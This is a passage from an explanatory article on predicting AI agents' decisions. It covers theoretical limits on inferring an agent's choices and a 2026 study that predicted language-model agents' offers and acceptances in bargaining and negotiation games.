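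If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, someone predicting its actions can't rule any out, however much data she has. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities, but allowing for small errors in its beliefs widens them. When its beliefs are exact, the agent's expected gain from choosing A over B could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. With errors of up to 0.1 in the probabilities, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88.

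Lowering the agent's entropy wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because none of it comes from random choice. Past exploration can even help the observer, because the theorems require data on the results of every action, and an agent that had always chosen A would not have produced any data on B. Bellot and colleagues suggest that such data may be available if the agent explores for a while before settling on a course of action.

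These are limits on what an observer can know for certain. She may still guess well if she has a reasonable idea of what the agent believes.

### Predicting AI negotiators from a few games

In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) measured how well a program can predict the decisions of unfamiliar language-model agents. They trained it on games between 13 leading language models, then tested it on 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition in December 2025. In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money that may lose value with each round of delay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of an item.

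The program was given up to 16 earlier games played by the agent it was predicting. It combined the offers so far, the text of the conversation and the internal state of a small language model that had processed both. The program did not use the small model's own answer.

One task was to predict whether an agent would accept an offer. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a random acceptance above a random rejection, so guessing scores 0.5. After 16 earlier games, the scores were:

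| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Full program, best version | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Same program without the small model's internal state | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Asking a large language model directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The program predicted an agent better after observing its earlier games. In bargaining, the best version scored only 0.67 with no earlier games to learn from. Without information about which games belonged to the same agent, one version's score fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in bargaining, but only from 0.83 to 0.82 in negotiation. Individual habits therefore seem to matter more in bargaining, while most of the useful information in negotiation seems to come from the state of the game.

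The program also predicted how much an agent would offer. When the sum to divide was $10,000, using the small model's internal state reduced the typical error from $552 to $473. In negotiation, using the internal state did not clearly improve the predictions, because earlier offers already predicted the next one well.

The large language model in the comparison was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the models behind the students' agents. It still predicted those agents less well than the full program did, although newer models might do better. Shapira and colleagues did not train any of the agents to be predictable, so we can't infer from the scores whether such training would help.

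Being predictable might not have been in the agents' interest. The student teams were competing for a $2,000 prize, and an opponent that knew the lowest offer an agent would accept would have had little reason to offer more.
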